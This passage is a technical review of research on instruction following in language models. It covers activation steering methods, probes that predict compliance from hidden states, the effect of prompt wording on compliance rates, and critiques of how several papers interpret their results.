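| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 (84.6) | 81.7 (79.3) | 89.8 (82.2) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 (88.6) | 79.0 (84.0) | 83.2 (84.5) |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 (81.5) | 62.5 (80.6) | 85.5 (75.5) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 (94.8) | 88.7 (94.6) | 93.1 (94.6) |

Token-specific strength yields gains of 7 to 24 points, well above the 2 to 6 that Heo and colleagues found. These figures don't show which method is better, because the benchmarks differ and format instructions probably suit steering better than keywords do. But part of the improvement comes from varying the strength, since a constant-strength vector that Heyman and Vandeputte trained in the same way scored 2 to 11 points lower. Token-specific steering also made three of the models less coherent, with the largest drop, 6 points, in the model that gained most.

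Their results also suggest that one direction may not be enough, even for a single instruction. They tried training the function to reproduce the written instruction's effect on the hidden states, but for several instruction types it barely learned to do so. They suspect that these instructions move the state in more than one direction. Training only for the right output worked better in most cases.

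*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes a steering method that uses no vector. A model decides how much attention to give each earlier token by comparing the current position with that token's stored "key". The method multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by 100. At each step, it accepts the steered model's most likely token only if the unsteered model gives that token at least half the probability of its own most likely token. Otherwise it halves the number of steered layers and tries again, and if nothing passes, it uses the unsteered prediction.

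On IFEval, this raised the share of prompts on which Llama-3.1-8B followed every instruction from 73.5% to 78.8%. GPT-4o mini rated text quality about the same, at 4.40 out of 5 against 4.39, and judged that the share of responses achieving the prompt's main goal rose from 85% to 92%. Generation was about 16% slower. The check is important because accuracy dropped steeply when Kang and Kim kept a strong push on at every step. Two earlier methods that change attention, PASTA and SpotLight, scored 66.7% and 59.7% at their recommended settings, both worse than no steering.

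The gains were smaller on other models. Averaged over prompts and individual instructions, they ranged from 0.3 points for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 3.2 points for a Qwen model with 3 billion, which is close to what Heo and colleagues report. Kang and Kim also tried putting asterisks around the instruction, which raised Llama-3.1-8B from 73.5% to 75.3% but lowered the scores of all three Qwen models they tested. The Llama-3.1-8B gain was nearly as large as the gain from steering Llama-2-7B along D.

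## What the direction represents

Steering along D changes some responses but does not show what D represents. Heo and colleagues considered three candidates: the model's familiarity with the task, the difficulty of the instruction, and the wording of the prompt. They altered prompts to vary each one and checked which change moved the prompt representation in the direction closest to D.

### Three changes to a prompt

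They started with 20 IFEval-simple prompts that forbid certain keywords, and made five variants of each prompt for each kind of change.

| Change | What stays the same | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| More familiar task | The instruction | A task with lower perplexity replaces the original |
| Easier instruction | The task | The instruction lists fewer keywords |
| New wording | The meaning of both | GPT-4 rewrites the task and the instruction |

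Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, so low perplexity usually indicates familiar material. The paper's choice of lower-perplexity tasks is consistent with this, but the paper also states that high perplexity indicates a familiar task, which is probably a mistake.

For an original prompt with representation h₀ and variants with representations h₁ to h₅, the test computes

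Δ = (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ + h₅)/5 − h₀

cos(Δ, D) = (Δ·D) / (‖Δ‖ ‖D‖)

A cosine of 1 means the change moved the state exactly along D, and 0 means it moved the state at right angles to D. The test covered only Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. In both, rewording aligned with D more closely than the other two changes did. Heo and colleagues base their conclusion about phrasing on this comparison.

Some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning of the prompt. In the paper's example, a request for "keywords such as coding, Python, computer, experience" becomes one for "four words coding, Python, computer, or experience". The words are examples in the first version, while the second seems to require four words but joins them with "or". GPT-4 both wrote the new versions and checked that their meaning had not changed.

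### What the cosines can show

Heo and colleagues plot the cosines and compare the three changes only with one another, not with chance. A fairer baseline than random directions would replace D with the weights of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Random directions are too lenient a baseline because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and D comes from training on those same states. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, which is 0.016 for Llama-2-7B and 0.014 for Llama-2-13B, whose hidden states contain 5,120 numbers. Even a cosine of 0.1 would be far above chance by that standard.

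A cosine also ignores distance. Since D holds the probe's weights, a shift of Δ changes the probe's score by

‖D‖ × ‖Δ‖ × cos(Δ, D)

The ranking by cosine does not establish which change affects the probe's forecast most, because movement along D also depends on the size of the overall shift. Suppose a rewording moves the state by 10 units with a cosine of 0.10, and a new task moves it by 40 units with a cosine of 0.05. The rewording moves the state only 1 unit along D, while the new task moves it 2, despite its lower cosine. A new task could well cause the larger overall shift because it changes the content of the prompt.

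A simpler possible explanation for the ranking is that the probe mainly recognizes the instruction type. Its scores on new tasks are consistent with this, and because every instruction type comes with the same tasks, training does little to make the probe sensitive to the task. To recognize the type, the probe must rely on wording that differs between types, such as "do not include". Rewriting the instruction changes that wording, while changing the task or shortening the list of banned words does not. One check would be to compute the cosine between D and the average difference in representation between prompts that require keywords and prompts that forbid them.

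### Wording as an explanation for failures

From this result, Heo and colleagues argue that models fail on clear instructions because small differences in phrasing can disrupt how the model encodes the prompt. They also argue that prompt engineering, or rewriting prompts to get better responses, works by moving the representation from the failure side to the success side. On their conference poster, they write that the link to phrasing "explains why" both happen. In the paper's discussion of limitations, they write more cautiously that the meaning of the direction "remains an open question".

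The explanation holds only if rewording changes compliance by moving the state along D. The cosines are evidence only of the movement. Heo and colleagues do not report whether the models obeyed the reworded prompts more often than the originals. Compliance could have risen a lot, since the four models obeyed only 19 to 36% of the prompts that forbid keywords. The test also covers only this instruction type, and D does not predict compliance across types.

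The missing experiment would need little new material. Researchers would have the model respond to each original prompt and to several rewordings, then check every response with IFEval's program. They would compute how far each rewording moved the state along D and test whether that shift predicted the change in compliance. Suppose the model fails a prompt that bans the word "skills". The prompt has a probe score of −0.8, and two rewordings score 0.6 and −1.1. If the explanation is right, the model should comply more often with rewordings like the first than with rewordings like the second.

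This design would also help with the problem of instruction type. All versions of a prompt share its task, type and keywords, so a probe could not predict which versions succeed from these alone. The comparison works even with greedy decoding because each version has its own prompt representation.

A correlation would still not prove that D carries the effect. To test that, researchers could take rewordings that turned failures into successes and cancel only their movement along D. With u = D/‖D‖ and h′ the state after rewording, the edit is

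h_edited = h′ − ((h′ − h₀)·u)u

If the failures came back, D would be part of the reason the rewording worked. The edit would have to be made at a layer early enough for later layers to use it.

### How much wording changes compliance

Wording affects compliance even in much stronger models. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the task, the requirement and the checking program fixed and varied only how the prompt stated the requirement. For example, they replaced "Answer using exactly eight words" with "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". They tested up to 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 100 short requests and collected three responses to each version. The table shows average compliance in percent, excluding two Gemini models that gave very short answers whatever the wording.

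| Requirement | Models | Direct wording | "Avoid" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number of words | 11 | 49.5 | 28.9 |
| Keyword exactly once | 6 | 77.4 | 44.3 |
| Between 8 and 12 words | 6 | 89.4 | 80.6 |
| Valid JSON and nothing else | 6 | 13.1 | 20.6 |

In the keyword test, the models usually failed by leaving the keyword out. Across seven models, the share of responses without it rose from 23% to 59% under the "avoid" wording. That wording may have led some models to read the requirement to use the word as a prohibition.

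Positive phrasing can also lower compliance, almost as much as negative phrasing does. In a comparison of nine models, compliance was 54.9% with the direct wording, 33.8% with "avoid" and 36.7% with the positive sentence "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 80.7% with the direct wording to 35.7% with the positive sentence, but scored 83.0% with "avoid". GPT-5.5, which ran with its reasoning turned off, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 58.3% with the direct wording, 56.7% with the positive sentence and 42.0% with "avoid".

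These gaps do not come from wording that would also confuse a human reader. Five annotators all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, but this wording lowered compliance by 12 points. Rewording a prompt can also produce large gains, but the best wording depends on the model. In the JSON test, the "avoid" wording raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 7% to 55% but lowered DeepSeek Chat's from 71% to 62%.

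Several of these wordings are awkward, and ordinary paraphrases like those in Heo and colleagues' test probably matter less. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to reword each of IFEval's 541 prompts three times. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the prompts in their original wording and 90.4% in all four wordings, so about 30 prompts passed as originally written but failed in at least one rewording. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, the figures were 61.6% and 48.4%.

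These figures also show that much of the model's success does not depend on wording. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had a 61.6% chance of passing each version, independently of the others, it would pass all four 0.616⁴ ≈ 14% of the time. The actual figure is more than three times as high, so some prompts are consistently easier than others across phrasings. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that phrasing matters more than difficulty, at least for ordinary paraphrases. Neither team examined hidden states, so their results confirm that wording matters but don't show that it works through a direction like D.

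### Many skills or one mechanism

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, argue that models follow instructions by coordinating many separate skills, with no general mechanism for satisfying constraints. They studied nine tasks, including counting characters, excluding a word, writing in a formal register, and writing on a given topic. They trained specialist probes on each task to detect whether a response met the request, and general probes on all nine tasks together. The table gives the probes' average accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5.

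| Model | General probe | Mean of the nine specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The modest gap is weak evidence against a shared mechanism, because one probe has to fit nine tasks while each specialist probe fits only one. The averages also cover every layer and position, including some where no probe performs well.

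Transfer between tasks is a more direct test, and it was mostly weak. Among the exceptions, Llama's topic probe scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on sentiment and word exclusion. Rocchetti and Ferrara interpret such cases as related tasks sharing skills, but writing about sports and leaving out the word "dog" have no obvious skill in common.

They also tested whether the probes for different tasks relied on the same information. For one task, they trained a probe, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell below 0.55. They then removed all of those directions from the states for a second task and measured the loss in that task's probe:

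normalized drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 gives 0.5, so the probe lost half of its advantage over guessing. Most pairs of tasks showed little dependence, and the dependence that did appear was often one-way. In Llama, for example, the topic probe relied on information from the sentiment and word exclusion tasks. Removing the general probe's directions had little effect on most specialist probes.

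Rocchetti and Ferrara call this causal ablation, but it affects only the probes. The models did not write new responses with the directions removed, so the result concerns which information the probes share, not which skills the models use. Some of the probes may not be specific to instructions. In Qwen, ordinary text continuations with no instruction often activated the probes' directions more strongly than the nine tasks did. Llama's directions were more specific for most tasks.

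Rocchetti and Ferrara cite the direction that Heo and colleagues found as possible evidence for a general property, but Heo and colleagues had already concluded that no global direction exists. The two teams therefore disagree less than they first seem to. Both find that a linear rule learned from one kind of instruction usually fails on another. A common mechanism is still possible, since a model could use the same process for every instruction but represent the result differently each time.

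### Probes near chance before the response

The two teams seem to disagree about when the signal appears. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that accuracy stayed near 0.5 at the positions between the user's prompt and the response. It rose sharply once the response began, stayed between 0.85 and 0.95, and peaked at the final token. They conclude that models monitor constraints while writing and do little planning beforehand.

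However, their dataset makes prediction from the prompt nearly impossible. The researchers ran each model they studied on a fixed collection of responses from four language models and several text corpora. They created failures by pairing a prompt with a correct response to a different version of the same task. For example, a prompt for a 5-word sentence appears with a 5-word sentence as a success and with a 20-word sentence as a failure.

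Before the response starts, the model has processed exactly the same text in both cases, so its hidden state is identical. If half of the responses paired with each prompt are successes, then

P(success | prompt representation) = 0.5

and no probe, linear or otherwise, can do better than chance. The result would be the same even if the model could forecast its own compliance perfectly, because most of the responses are not its own.

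Heo and colleagues took each label from the response the same model then wrote, so their labels can depend on the prompt representation. The near-chance result therefore does not contradict their forecasts.

The choice of responses may also explain why the two teams got such different results partway through a response. Heo and colleagues' probes did little better than chance at that stage. Their failed responses include resumes whose only fault is one banned word, which may not have appeared yet. Many of Rocchetti and Ferrara's failed responses are answers to a different request, such as a sports article in place of a business one, and the mismatch is often clear from the first few words. A probe that detects this mismatch shows that the model represents it, but not that the model uses it to control its own writing.
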